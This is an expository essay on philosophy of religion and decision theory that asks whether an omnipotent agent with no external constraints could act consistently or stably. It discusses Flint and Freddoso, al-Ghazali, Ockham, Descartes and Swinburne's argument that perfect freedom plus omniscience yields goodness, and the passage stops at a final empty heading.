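# Whether an agent with unlimited power and no constraints can be consistent or stable

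## What unlimited power, no constraints and stability mean

Omnipotence is the greatest power an agent could have. Philosophers have discussed it mainly as an attribute of God, and most of their work concerns whether the idea contains a contradiction and whether an all-powerful being could also be perfectly good. It is also not obvious what would make an omnipotent agent act consistently. People who keep their promises usually have a reputation to protect, laws to obey and limited means of escaping the consequences of breaking their word, but an omnipotent agent has none of these pressures. Decision theorists and AI researchers face a related problem when they describe idealised agents that pursue a goal with no practical limit on their means.

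The answer depends a good deal on the definition of unlimited power. Some definitions cover only what an agent can bring about. Others also cover how it chooses, and these may make the agent a little more stable by definition.

### Two accounts of omnipotence

Most philosophers define omnipotence by comparison with other possible beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence* defines an agent as omnipotent if no being could have more overall power. Power here means ability plus opportunity, so an agent with every ability would not be omnipotent if circumstances kept it from using them. Descartes seems to have thought that an omnipotent being has power even over logic, but very few philosophers have agreed with him.

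More exact definitions use the idea of a possible world, which is a complete way things could have been. A claim is necessary if it is true in every possible world, and contingent if it is true in some and false in others. For example, it is necessary that all cubes have a shape. A thing's essential properties are those it has in every world in which it exists. Seven is essentially odd, but an honest woman is only contingently honest if she lies in some possible world.

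Flint and Freddoso (1983), in *Maximal Power*, measure power by the states of affairs that an agent can bring about. They prefer states of affairs to tasks because tasks give odd results. For example, Smith cannot say something that only Jones is saying, but this is not a weakness in Smith. They hold that an omnipotent agent need not be able to bring about several kinds of states of affairs, including those that nobody could possibly bring about and those ruled out by the past. If Jones played basketball two days ago, the agent need not be able to make it the case now that he has never played.

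A further exemption concerns other people's free choices. Flint and Freddoso hold a libertarian view of freedom, on which no prior cause is sufficient to produce a free act. Suppose that Jones, in certain circumstances, would freely decide not to write to his wife. An omnipotent agent can place Jones in those circumstances, but it cannot make him freely write to her there. Flint and Freddoso call truths of this kind counterfactuals of freedom, and they argue that for every agent there are many that it cannot alter.

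Their definition combines these exemptions. An agent S is omnipotent at time t in world W if and only if S has the power at t to bring about every state of affairs p that meets two conditions. First, p is not one of the counterfactuals of freedom outside S's control. Second, there is a world W* that has the same history as W up to t, in which the same counterfactuals outside S's control are true, and in which someone, not necessarily S, brings about p at t.

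The word "someone" in Flint and Freddoso's test excludes McEar, a character Alvin Plantinga introduced to recent philosophy in 1967. McEar can scratch his left ear and is essentially incapable of doing anything else. He would be omnipotent if omnipotence were the power to do whatever is possible *for that agent*. He fails Flint and Freddoso's test because other agents could do a great many things that he cannot. They trace the same worry to an anonymous note, in a manuscript of the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, about a Socrates who can perform only one action.

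Erik Wielenberg excludes McEar differently, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence*. He proposes that an agent is omnipotent if lack of power is never even part of the reason it cannot bring something about. This definition relies on the notion of lack of power, which philosophers have found hard to analyse.

*Understanding omnipotence* (Pearce and Pruss, 2012) explains omnipotence in terms of the will. Human power is limited in two ways: we are not wholly free in what we will, and we often fail to carry out what we have willed. An omnipotent being would have perfect freedom of will and perfect efficacy of will. The case of McEar, who can only scratch his ear, shows why efficacy is not enough. If scratching his ear is also the only thing he can will, he always gets what he wills, but he is as feeble as before because he is not free to will anything else.

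Leftow (2014), in *Omnipotence, Evil and What's in God*, rejects the idea that an omnipotent being must get whatever it wills. If such a being were ignorant or irrational, it could will itself the power to change the past or to make contradictions true. On his view there are plausibly no such powers, so the being would not get what it willed but would still be omnipotent. He points out that the usual medieval definitions of omnipotence, and most modern ones, concern a range of possible effects and do not require every act of will to succeed.

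The choice between the two accounts affects what one can expect of the agent. Flint and Freddoso's definition leaves open whether the agent is good, whether it knows everything, and even whether it will still be omnipotent tomorrow, so nothing about its conduct follows from its power. Pearce and Pruss require a perfectly free will, and if a will is free only when it responds to reasons, then an omnipotent agent must be at least somewhat rational. It seems better to begin with Flint and Freddoso's definition, because the other would already assume part of what needs explaining.

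It is simplest to suppose that there is only one omnipotent agent, because a rival of equal power would be an obstacle, which the question rules out. If one such agent tried to move a feather while another tried to keep it still, they could not both succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry presents this as a reason to think that two omnipotent agents could not coexist, though Richard Swinburne and Leftow both think that they could.

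### External constraints and an agent's own nature

An external constraint is anything independent of an agent that restricts what it can choose or achieve, such as a prisoner's walls or shackles. Many philosophers of religion hold that a free God must have no external constraints. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Freedom*, Leftow gave the most detailed defence of this view in a 2023 chapter. He argues that neither logic, natural law, the past nor the choices of free creatures could bind God.

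Leftow holds that logic and mathematics arise out of God's nature and so are not external to God. Even if that is wrong, he thinks they only mark where possibilities end, since there is no round square that logic prevents God from drawing. *Are God's Hands Tied By Logic?* defends the opposite view, that logic binds any possible language and so places a significant limit on what God can do. The dispute is partly over the word "limit". Whoever is right, logic does little to make an agent stable. It rules out a mountain that both exists and does not exist at the same time, but it leaves an agent free to raise the mountain on Monday and level it on Tuesday.

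Leftow argues that, on several prominent accounts of what laws of nature are, they cannot count as external constraints on God. Flint and Freddoso lean toward a view that would support his argument, on which laws describe the dispositions of natural things. For example, potassium is disposed to ignite in contact with oxygen, and it could keep that disposition even if a supernatural agent stopped a particular piece from burning.

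The past seems a harder case, since Leftow agrees that God cannot change it. He replies that if God is outside time, God created time, and if God is within time, time is a consequence of God's nature. Either way, the restriction does not come from outside God. This reply works only for a being that created time or whose nature gives rise to it. An omnipotent agent as Flint and Freddoso define it need not be a creator. It might have acquired its power recently, and then it would have a past that it did nothing to bring about.

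Leftow argues that creatures who choose freely do not constrain God either, because God permits whatever they do and could always destroy them or stop sustaining them. Graham Oppy, in *Omnipotence*, describes a similar "power of veto" that a creator would keep over everything in its universe. This reply is weaker than the others, because a veto cannot make Jones freely write a letter if he would freely refuse to. That limits what the agent can achieve, even if it does not limit what the agent can choose to attempt. The exception hardly matters for stability, since what Jones would do does not determine what an omnipotent agent will do about him.

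An agent with no external constraints can still be constrained by its own nature. *The Essential Divine Perfection Objection to the Free Will Defense* quotes the philosopher Quentin Smith's definitions of three kinds of freedom. A person is externally free to do something if nothing other than herself determines whether she does it. She is internally free if her past physical and psychological states, together with causal laws, do not determine whether she does it. She is logically free if there is a possible world in which she acts differently. An agent could be externally free without being internally or logically free, and it would then be perfectly stable without any external constraint.

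A nature of this sort may or may not be fixed. Thomas Talbott, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on divine freedom, distinguishes a person's essence, the set of her essential properties, from her character traits and dispositions, which she could have lacked. An honest character can help explain why someone tells the truth, even though the same person could have become a liar. If honesty were part of her essence, that would be impossible.

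### Whether freedom requires being able to do otherwise

An agent whose essence settles what it does could not have done anything else, and some philosophers conclude that it would not be free. They hold that a person acts freely only if she could have chosen otherwise at the time of acting (the alternative-possibilities condition). Thomas Flint and William Rowe both apply this condition to God. The condition is intuitively appealing, and it also matters in debates about evil. Many theists argue that God allows wrongdoing because human freedom is very valuable, and this argument requires a kind of freedom that leaves people able to do wrong. Because these theists value such freedom so highly in humans, they find it natural to ascribe it to God too.

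Most recent writers on divine freedom deny that it always requires alternatives. If God exists in every possible world and is essentially perfectly good, God acts badly in none of them, and these writers do not want to conclude that God's good acts are unfree. On one intermediate position, God lacks freedom over morally significant actions but still chooses freely among innocent alternatives. Plantinga calls an action morally significant for someone if doing it would be wrong and refraining right, or the other way round. T. Ryan Byerly takes another intermediate position, that it is enough for God to have the *ability* to act wrongly, even if God necessarily never wills to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Divine Freedom* mention the obvious reply that such an ability provides no genuine alternative.

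The condition allows for steady conduct, because it requires only that a free agent be able to depart from its usual course, not that it ever do so. Someone might be free to lie on each of a thousand occasions and tell the truth every time. But if the condition holds for every free action, no action can be both necessary and free, so a free agent's good conduct cannot be guaranteed.

### Four senses of "consistent or stable"

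People who ask whether an omnipotent agent could be consistent may mean any of four things. One is whether we can describe the agent without contradiction. The best-known challenge is the paradox of the stone, which is about whether an omnipotent agent can make a stone that it cannot move. If the agent is essentially omnipotent, such a stone is impossible, and failing to make an impossible object shows no lack of power. If it is only contingently omnipotent, it can make and move the stone, then give up its omnipotence and find the stone too heavy. Neither case involves a contradiction. But a consistent description tells us very little about behaviour, since even an omnipotent agent that acted on every passing whim could be described without contradiction.

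An agent is consistent in character if it acts over time from the same settled values and dispositions, even if it never does the same thing twice. For example, a doctor who gives a drug to one patient but withholds it from another who is allergic to it acts from the same concern both times.

An agent is stable if its values and resolutions persist through time and changing circumstances. An agent that acts from kindness for a thousand years and then, overnight, comes to care only about symmetry has a consistent character for those thousand years, but its values do not last. Conversely, an agent might keep the same values forever but often act against them through weakness of will. On Leftow's account, omnipotence does not exclude irrationality, so power alone would not prevent this.

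Oppy argues for one limited form of persistence. He considers a creator that has vast knowledge and total control of its universe until some chance process begins. Nothing can surprise the creator before then, so it has no reason to revise its plan, and Oppy concludes that there is no possible world in which it departs from the plan before chance enters. The argument depends on the creator's knowledge as much as its power. It also depends on the assumption that the creator keeps wanting what it wanted at the start. An agent whose values could change might abandon a plan without learning anything new.

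Predictability is how well a given observer can foresee what an agent does, and it depends on the observer as well as the agent. Leftow suggests that an omnipotent being could leave creation to chance by willing that either some universe appears or none does. An agent could go further and settle everything by rolling a fair die, flattening a mountain whenever it rolls a six. An observer who knows the odds can forecast, to within a narrow margin, how many mountains it will flatten in six thousand rolls. Always consulting the die could count as a settled policy, but the forecast would be just as good if the agent had no attachment to the die and its choices merely happened to occur at those odds, with no character behind them.

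Suppose that for a million years an agent has wanted only one thing, the survival of as many species as possible. It drains a lake and floods the valley next to it because of what some beetles will do in nine hundred years. Its character is consistent and its values are stable, but a farmer in the valley who knows nothing about the beetles would find its actions harder to predict than the roll of a die.

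## The argument that an unconstrained agent must be arbitrary

An agent that can do anything might still want only one thing, such as the survival of as many species as possible. Some philosophers have worried, though, that an agent with no external constraints would have to be arbitrary, with no more tendency to do one thing than another. The argument for this has four steps:

1. The agent can do anything possible.
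2. Nothing independent of the agent settles which of these things it does.
3. So there is no reason to expect one action from it more than another.
4. So it has no stable conduct.

Outside pressures do help people behave consistently, which makes the argument tempting. For example, a cashier is more likely to give the right change if she works on camera and her employer can fire her.

### Nature without necessary connections

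The Muslim theologian al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, described a vivid form of the argument as an objection to his own view of cause and effect. In *Tahafut al-Falasifa (Incoherence of the Philosophers)*, he argues that when people see cotton burn as it touches fire, they see only that the contact and the burning happen together, not that one produces the other. He imagines a blind man who gains his sight during the day. The man supposes that opening his eyes is enough to make him see colours, and discovers only at sunset that he also needed the sun. In the same way, the real cause of the burning may be something no one observes. Al-Ghazali holds that God burns the cotton, either directly or through angels, and that God could let fire touch cotton without burning it or satisfy someone's hunger without food.

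The background to this view is occasionalism, the doctrine that God produces every event directly and created things cause nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *al-Ghazali* traces it to al-Ash'ari, the founder of al-Ghazali's theological school. Al-Ash'ari taught that attributes such as colour and weight last only a moment, so God must recreate them at every moment. A ball rolls because God creates its atoms in a slightly different place each time. Scholars disagree about whether al-Ghazali was an occasionalist. Marmura thought he never gave the doctrine up, while Griffel and Moad think he left open whether God acts directly or through created causes. On both interpretations, he denies that any cause makes its effect necessary, and this denial provokes the objection.

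The objector says that if everything depends on God's will, and that will has no definite course but may be "varied and arbitrary", then anything might be happening. A man who left a book at home could not rule out that it had turned into a horse and was fouling his library. He might wonder whether a stranger he met had been a piece of fruit in the market that morning. There might even be wild beasts in front of him that God had not allowed him to see.

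William of Ockham, writing about two centuries later, attributed similar powers to God. According to Kilcullen's *Ockham's Philosophical Theology*, Ockham held that God can do anything that involves no contradiction. It follows that God could do directly whatever he does through created causes. For example, God could have arranged to do all the burning himself whenever fire came near something combustible. Ockham also thought that nobody can prove from an effect that a particular thing is a man, because an angel could produce the same effect.

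Ockham applied this reasoning to perception. In *On God's Power*, he argues that seeing is a quality in its own right, distinct from the thing seen, so it could occur without contradiction when no object exists. This alone would not deceive anyone because, as Kilcullen explains, Ockham thought that direct awareness of a thing allows a person to judge correctly whether it exists. A person whom God made directly aware of a nonexistent thing would therefore know that it did not exist. But God could still deceive people by giving them a different kind of thought that made them believe in something that was not there. An observer trying to understand God would then be relying on evidence that God had produced.

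Ockham's God is just as free to decide rewards and punishments. God owes creatures nothing, and so could annihilate a good person without injustice, or give eternal life to someone who had neither faith nor grace. According to Kilcullen, God could even decree that a person who was good on Tuesday would have eternal life, while a person who was good on Wednesday would not. Ockham did not think God had made such a decree. But a ruler who could choose a rule like that seems able to choose any rule, and it is hard to see why anyone should expect a sensible one.

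### Choosing the truths of arithmetic

Both of these writers hold that even an all-powerful agent cannot bring about a contradiction. Al-Ghazali says that no one has power over the impossible, such as affirming and denying the same claim. God cannot put a man inside his house and outside it at the same time, because being inside means not being outside.

Descartes removed even this limit. In letters to Marin Mersenne from 1630 onwards (Des Chene 2005, *Eternal Truths & Laws*), he held that the eternal truths, including those of mathematics, depend on God's will. He wrote that God laid them down as a king lays down laws in his kingdom. He thought that if they were independent of God, God would be subject to them, as Jupiter was to the Fates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Modal Metaphysics* describes these truths as the product of God's "free and wholly unconstrained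 activity". Descartes said that God could have made it false that twice four is eight.

Descartes's view broke with Ockham as well as with common sense. *The foundations of modality and conceivability in Descartes and his predecessors* traces a tradition through Duns Scotus, Ockham and Suárez in which any intellect must start from truths about what is possible or necessary. Descartes rejected this idea and held that God established even what makes sense to an intellect.

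The usual objection is that this makes arithmetic contingent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the reasoning, which uses only standard modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity:

- It is possible that God makes 2 × 4 = 9.
- Necessarily, if God makes 2 × 4 = 9, then 2 × 4 = 9.
- So it is possible that 2 × 4 = 9.

Descartes did not accept the conclusion, and his readers have looked for a way to help him avoid it. The philosopher Edwin Curley suggested that for Descartes the eternal truths are necessary but not *necessarily* necessary. God made it impossible for twice four to be nine, but need not have done so. This means giving up the common principle that whatever is necessary is necessarily so. *Descartes on Necessity and the Laws of Nature* finds Curley's account unattractive for logic and mathematics but plausible for laws of nature. Other interpreters think Descartes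 meant only that nothing other than God determined what God decreed, not that God had alternatives. Even this milder reading is enough for the second step of the argument to hold for logic as well as for fire and cotton.

Descartes's case is the most extreme because it threatens the meaning of the word "consistent". To call someone consistent is to say that her actions do not conflict. If she keeps all her promises, for example, she breaks none of them. An agent that could make contradictions true could, as Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1964, make a stone too heavy for it to lift and then lift the stone. It could also keep every promise and break every promise, so calling it consistent would not rule out any action.

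Descartes's God has made contradictions false, so "consistent" has its usual meaning in the actual world. But God's choice of logic could not itself have been consistent or inconsistent with anything, because it set the standard for telling the two apart. It is also unclear whether that standard will last, since God might repeal it as a king can repeal his laws. If God's will never changes, arithmetic will not change either, but arithmetic then depends on the stability of God's will and cannot help to explain it.

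### What an agent could do and what it would do

The argument wrongly bases what an observer should expect on what the agent can do. An agent's power determines which options are open to it, but not how likely it is to choose each one.

Suppose an agent has 1,000 options, and exactly one would save a herd of elephants from a drought. An observer who knows nothing about the agent may give each option a probability of 0.001. A second observer knows that the agent wants the elephants to live, so she gives the rescue a probability of 0.95. She divides the remaining 0.05 evenly among the other 999 options, giving each about 0.00005. She therefore thinks the rescue is about 19,000 times as likely as any particular alternative, although the agent can still choose any of the 1,000 options.

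External constraints would help much less. If something blocked 900 of the options but left the rescue open, the probability that the ignorant observer assigns to the rescue would rise only from 0.001 to 0.01.

Neither figure measures how steady the agent is. The figure of 0.001 reflects ignorance, and the second observer's 0.95 may fall short of 1 because she is unsure whether she has understood the situation. If she makes ten independent forecasts at 0.95, the chance that all ten come true is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. That leaves about a 0.40 chance of at least one surprise, even if the agent never wavers.

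Assigning equal probabilities to an omnipotent agent's options is also strange. The ignorant observer could have counted only two options, saving the elephants and not saving them, and given each a probability of 0.5. An omnipotent agent also presumably has infinitely many options, since it could create any number of stars. Under the standard rules of probability, these options cannot all be equally likely, because their probabilities must add up to one. If each had the same positive probability, the total would be more than one, and if each had a probability of zero, the total would be zero.

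The example works because the concern for elephants is the agent's own. The second step of the argument is only that nothing *independent* of the agent determines what it does, and an agent's aims are not independent of it. The conclusion that the agent must be arbitrary follows only if we also assume that nothing but an outside influence can make one action more likely than another. That assumption is false even for cashiers, since some would give the right change with the camera switched off.

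Al-Ghazali answers his objector by separating what God could do from what God will do. God could turn the book into a horse, but he has given people the knowledge that he will not. Al-Ghazali compares this to a prophet knowing that a certain traveller will not come home tomorrow, even though the traveller could. People ordinarily get this knowledge from repetition, because after seeing the same course of events many times they cannot help expecting it to continue. If God performs a miracle, he also stops creating the usual expectation in people's minds.

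This is a good answer to the claim that God's power makes knowledge of the future impossible. It is less helpful about why God keeps to a regular course, since it mostly explains why people are confident that he will. Al-Ghazali says more about this regularity in other works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on him notes that he often quotes a verse from the Qur'an, "You will not find any change in God's habit", and that he treats miracles as part of God's plan from the beginning. God's custom would then have no real exceptions, though it would include some very rare events.

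One might object that if God never departs from a custom, he must be unable to, and so it is not really a custom. The philosopher Avicenna, whom al-Ghazali was criticising, had a theory that implies something like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a statement is necessary if it is true whenever anyone makes it. On this view, fire burns cotton necessarily because it always burns cotton. By the same test, an agent that always tells the truth would be unable to lie.

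Al-Ghazali belonged to a tradition with a different idea of necessity. His teacher al-Juwayni pointed out that anyone who looks at a building understands, without having to see it change, that it could have been taller or had another shape. In the same way, an agent could leave a power unused forever and still have it.

### Absolute and ordained power

Christian theologians in medieval Europe had their own terms for this difference. God's absolute power covers everything he could do without contradiction, whatever he has decided, while his ordained power covers what he can do in accordance with his decisions. *The Absolute and Ordained Power of God in Sixteenth- and Seventeenth-Century Theology* quotes a description of the distinction as a "yes and no" answer to whether God could have arranged things differently. God could reward goodness only on Tuesdays by his absolute power, but not by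 his ordained power, because he has decided to give eternal life to everyone who dies in a state of grace.

One reply to the argument from no constraints is to distinguish God's absolute power from what God has decided to do. Absolute power covers anything possible, but what people can reasonably expect depends on what God has decided. There are two readings of this distinction, and the reply is more reassuring on one than on the other.

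On one reading, which was Ockham's, God has a single power, and "absolute power" and "ordained power" are two ways of considering it. In a passage that Kilcullen translates, Ockham explains that the word "able" has two senses and that God can do nothing in a disordered way. A miracle departs from the common course of nature but not from God's decrees, which allow for miracles. Absolute power is therefore not a further power that God might use later. The historian William Courtenay took Ockham to mean by it the possibilities "initially open to God", before any decision. Eugenio Randi, in *A Scotist Way of Distinguishing Between God's Absolute and Ordained Powers* (2016), says that this interpretation of Ockham seems to have won general agreement.

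The one-power reading does not rule out arbitrary action. If everything that God decides to do counts as ordained, then an agent that decided each morning by rolling a die would also act only by its ordained power. Kilcullen notes that it is unclear whether the decrees in Ockham's account are general laws or a plan that also includes single events. People could rely on a general law, but not on a plan that only listed unrelated events, even if God followed it exactly.

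On the other reading, absolute power is a standing power to override the established order, modeled on that of a ruler who normally governs by statute but might also act outside it. Duns Scotus, for instance, connected ordained power with acting by right and absolute power with acting in fact. Some writers came to identify God's absolute power with miracles and his ordained power with the ordinary course of nature. Choy (2001), in *Calvin and the Classical Definition of Absolute Power*, finds that late medieval writers increasingly used the term in a legal sense and attached more far-fetched speculations to it. Choy argues that John Calvin knew of this usage when he attacked the term.

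A ruler who can override the law at any time is more worrying than one who could only choose among laws at the beginning. But having this power does not determine whether the ruler will use it every day or once in ten thousand years. Estimating that again requires knowing something about the ruler's aims.

The two readings also leave open what keeps God to an order once he has chosen it. The theologian Alister McGrath thinks that on this medieval view God is bound by a necessity he has imposed on himself. Kilcullen has found no passage where Ockham mentions such a necessity, and concludes that "what God has freely chosen he can freely unchoose." He thinks nothing in Ockham's account of God's nature limits how God may treat creatures. If Kilcullen is right, the theory of ordained power describes what God has decided but does not explain why he keeps to it.

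### A will with no aims or reasons

Aims and reasons could explain why a decision lasts, but some accounts of God may not leave room for them. The doubt is greatest for theological voluntarism. In *Was Clarke a Voluntarist?*, Wolf (2022) describes voluntarists as holding that goodness, rationality, or both result from God's free will, so whatever God chooses is by definition best. Intellectualists, by contrast, hold that God's will always follows standards independent of it. Some writers also use "voluntarism" for Descartes's more extreme view that God has power over logic.

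If voluntarists are right about goodness, knowing that God is good does not help anyone predict what God will do. A God who turned every book into a horse would be just as good as one who left books alone. Intellectualists can use God's goodness to make predictions, just as the second observer uses the agent's concern for elephants.

In the 1930s Michael Foster argued that belief in an arbitrary divine will had helped to produce modern science. Nobody could work out by pure reason what such a God would create, so people had to observe what he had created. Peter Harrison has replied that most of the supposed voluntarists were not voluntarists in any significant sense, and Wolf argues the same about Samuel Clarke, despite Clarke's remark that God's reason is often his "mere will". Whether or not Foster was right about the history, observation is useful only if God's will stays the same long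 enough. A person who measures how fast stones fall on Monday learns nothing about Tuesday if God may choose again overnight without regard to his earlier choices.

An agent can have no reason for its first choice and still have aims afterwards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, al-Ghazali held that God's nature does not determine God's will, but also that God made the universe for a purpose. He compared the universe to a water clock. The builder plans the clock, constructs it and then supplies a measured flow of water to keep it going. The builder may have had no reason to want a clock rather than a fountain, but as long as he wants the clock to run, one can expect him to keep supplying the water.

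The argument from no constraints therefore succeeds only against a will that neither has aims nor responds to reasons. An agent that chose its aims for no reason still has aims, so the argument fails against it. If the eternal truths include truths about what is good or reasonable, Descartes's God comes close to being such a will when he chooses them, because he has no reasons to follow until he has chosen.

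Suppose an agent with no aims or reasons has left every book alone for a million years. If it had a purpose that books served, this record would be evidence of that purpose, and so a reason to expect the books to be safe tomorrow. Without a purpose, the record is a coincidence, and nothing about the agent makes it less likely to interfere with the books tomorrow than to leave them alone. If it did leave them alone forever, its conduct would be perfectly regular, but the agent would not be stable, because it would have no values or resolutions that could persist.

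## How reasons could settle what a free agent does

The argument from no constraints fails against an agent that responds to reasons. Some philosophers go further and argue that fewer constraints would make such an agent more stable. In *The Coherence of Theism*, Swinburne (1993) argues that an agent who knows everything and can be influenced only by reasons will always do what it has overriding reason to do, and so will be perfectly good. If he is right, unlimited freedom would make an agent more stable by removing the other influences that make people waver.

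### Swinburne's argument

Like Flint and Freddoso, Swinburne thinks that no prior cause is sufficient to produce a free action. People may be free in this sense, but many things still influence them. His example is a tired prisoner whose captors will let him sleep if he confesses. Tiredness makes a confession much more likely without forcing it. An agent is *perfectly* free if no such cause influences its choices.

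Swinburne denies that this makes the agent's choices random, because he thinks that anyone who acts has a purpose and so regards the action as good in at least one way. If someone goes to London to meet Jones, she must think that meeting Jones is good in some way. There are usually also reasons against going, and she has overriding reason to go if the reasons for going, taken together, outweigh them.

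Suppose a man says it would be better overall to go home than to go to the cinema, and then goes to the cinema. Swinburne thinks we would have to conclude that he was lying, that he had changed his mind, or that something other than reasons, such as a strong desire, had influenced him. When a desire leads someone to act against his better judgement, he shows weakness of will. If the man insisted that he had overriding reason to go home and that only reasons had influenced him, Swinburne thinks we could not understand him, because to acknowledge a reason for doing something is to be inclined to do it if nothing interferes.

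The argument can then run as follows:

1. An omniscient agent knows, for every action open to it, whether it has overriding reason to do it or to refrain.
2. A perfectly free agent does what it believes it has overriding reason to do, and refrains from what it believes it has overriding reason not to do.
3. An action is morally good if there is overriding reason to do it, and morally bad if there is overriding reason not to.
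4. So an omniscient and perfectly free agent does good actions and avoids bad ones.

Swinburne defends the third premise, which is a definition, by comparing two remarks. A man who says that his moral duty is to paint pictures rather than make people happy may be mistaken, but he does not seem to contradict himself, whereas a man who says that painting pictures *matters more* than doing his moral duty does. Swinburne concludes that, at least in one common use of the word, nothing can matter more than morality.

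This definition makes the conclusion less reassuring than it sounds. Swinburne says that a perfectly good agent would do anything of overriding importance, even if it brought no happiness to humans or other sentient beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfect Goodness* uses a more familiar idea of moral goodness, in which a good agent favours the welfare of humans and at least some other sentient beings. To prove that an agent is good in this sense, Swinburne would also have to show that everyone has strong reasons to care about welfare.

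### A single choice

Suppose that a dam will burst at night, while 300 people are asleep in the village below. An engineer doesn't warn them out of ignorance, because he misread a gauge and thinks the dam is sound. A watchman knows that it will burst, but he gives in to temptation and takes a property developer's money to keep quiet. His colleague refuses the money and decides to sound the alarm, but she is exhausted and, from weakness of will, keeps putting off getting out of bed until it is too late, and the villagers drown.

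The agent Swinburne describes has none of these failings. It knows when the dam will burst and who will drown. It also knows that it has overriding reason to save the villagers, assuming nothing equally important counts against doing so. It has no use for money and never gets tired. Only the reasons are left to influence its choice, and they favour saving the villagers, so it does. The reasons might not determine every detail, since strengthening the wall and lowering the water might be equally good ways to save them.

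However, the argument does not quite show that the agent saves everyone. Saving 200 villagers and letting 100 drown might still be better than doing nothing, and so might count as a good action. Bradley Bowen raised this gap with Swinburne in emails that he published in *Swinburne on the Perfect Goodness of God* (2012). He pointed out that Swinburne defines a perfectly good person as one who always does the *best* action when there is one, while the argument concludes only that the agent does *good* actions.

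Swinburne replied that he could have drawn a stronger conclusion, that the agent does the best action if there is one. If several actions are equally good and better than all the rest, it does one of those. Sometimes no action is best or equal best. For example, if more solar systems are always better, however many God creates, he could have done better by creating more. In that case, Swinburne says, a perfectly good agent does something good.

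He agreed with Bowen that this conclusion needs a stronger premise, on which the agent follows its beliefs about what is best and not only about what is good. He later approved Bowen's revised argument, which includes such a premise. Swinburne had already stated most of it in a note in *The Coherence of Theism*, where he says that a perfectly free agent who can do only one of several actions does the one it judges it has most reason to do. With this premise, the agent saves all 300 villagers.

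In a later post, *The Perfect Goodness of God*, Bowen derived the claim that if an agent is perfectly free and omniscient, it always does the best action when there is one. But he also worried that proving an "if" statement does not prove that one claim entails the other. For example, it is true that if zebras have stripes then triangles have three sides, but stripes have nothing to do with triangles. This worry matters little for stability, because if every premise in the derivation is a necessary truth, there is no possible world in which a perfectly free and omniscient agent fails to do the best action available. The more serious doubt is whether the premises are true.

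### Why the agent's reasons would not drift

An agent that always followed its reasons would still be unstable if those reasons changed overnight. Swinburne's view of morality makes such a change unlikely. He argues that two actions cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way, such as how much pain they cause. So if the agent has overriding reason to save the village on Tuesday, it has the same reason on Wednesday unless something relevant has changed. A decree that rewarded goodness only on Tuesdays would need some relevant difference between Tuesdays and other days to justify it.

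Swinburne also thinks that the most general moral truths are necessary. Whether someone owes a bookshop £10 depends on whether she has bought any books, but it could not have been false that people ought to pay their debts. An omnipotent agent cannot change such a truth any more than it can make a married bachelor, so Swinburne's God, unlike Descartes's, could not make genocide right by commanding it.

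He does accept that God's commands can create some new duties, much as a parent can make it a child's duty to go to bed at eight. But a command creates a duty only because a more general principle is already true, such as that people ought to please those who have done a great deal for them. So an agent could change what particular people ought to do by issuing commands, but not the principles that make those commands binding.

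### Deriving knowledge and freedom from power

Swinburne's argument begins with an agent that is omniscient and perfectly free, and on Flint and Freddoso's definition an omnipotent agent need not be either. Swinburne later tried to connect these properties. According to a review, *The Christian God by Richard Swinburne*, he argued in that 1994 book that all the divine properties follow from a single one, "pure, limitless, intentional power". (T. J. Mawson has argued more directly that omnipotence implies goodness.)

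Roughly, the derivation starts with an agent whose power is intentional (used on purpose), limitless (restricted only by logic) and pure (influenced only by reasons in how it is used). Limitless power makes the agent omnipotent, and pure power makes it perfectly free. People can do on purpose only what they know enough to aim at. For example, a doctor who cannot tell which of her patients has malaria cannot set out to cure only that patient. Ignorance would limit an agent's intentional power in the same way, so an agent without limits must know everything relevant to what it might do. Its goodness then follows from its freedom and knowledge.

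Swinburne has a further motive for deriving everything from one property. Part of his argument that God probably exists is that the hypothesis is simple, and he thinks it is simpler to suppose that someone has unlimited power or knowledge than some particular limited amount. Jeremy Gwiazda's *Richard Swinburne's argument to the simplicity of God via the infinite* (2009) challenges this claim to simplicity. In *The Coherence of Theism*, Swinburne says that nobody can be both omniscient and perfectly free, because no one can be certain of a free choice in advance, including the person who will make it. He avoids a contradiction by limiting omniscience to what it is possible to know at the time. Gwiazda objects that knowledge with this limit is no longer infinite, so by Swinburne's own standard it is not simple.

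Swinburne replied that the divine properties, as defined in *The Christian God* but not in the earlier book, all follow from pure, limitless, intentional power, so a person who has them is still of the simplest possible kind. This is a reasonable defence of God's simplicity if the derivation works. Even so, an agent that cannot foresee people's free choices may have to change its plans when they act unexpectedly, even though its values stay the same.

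A more serious difficulty is that using the word "pure" assumes perfect freedom from the start. An agent with limitless power could also have a craving to watch things burn. Swinburne thinks of hunger and tiredness as acting on people from outside, but this craving need not come from a body or anything else outside the agent. So an agent could have no external constraints and still not be perfectly free. Swinburne's argument also requires that the agent have no impulses of its own that compete with its reasons.

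### Whether there are moral truths to know

The argument also relies on there being truths about what an agent has overriding reason to do, since otherwise an omniscient agent would have no such truths to know. Swinburne defends the existence of these truths by comparing ethics with philosophy. Philosophers who argue about whether an effect could come before its cause start from simpler cases that nearly everyone agrees on, such as that no one can be older than his elder brother. People who argue about ethics also start from shared judgements and test one another's principles against new cases. Both subjects are full of unresolved disputes. Swinburne concludes that if philosophical claims can be true or false, moral claims can be too.

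He adds that people have a special motive for reasoning badly about ethics. A father who becomes convinced that corporal punishment is wrong will have to stop beating his children, while someone who changes his mind about chemistry can usually go on living as before. Some moral disagreement may therefore persist because people do not want to follow an argument to its conclusion.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that disagreement alone disproves moral truth. It does less to show that there are moral truths, because people who merely shared some attitudes would also have common ground to argue from. If there are no moral truths, an omniscient agent would know every fact about the dam and the villagers, but there would be no fact about whether it should save them. It might still act steadily on its preferences, but its knowledge would not determine them.

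### Whether knowing a reason is enough to act on it

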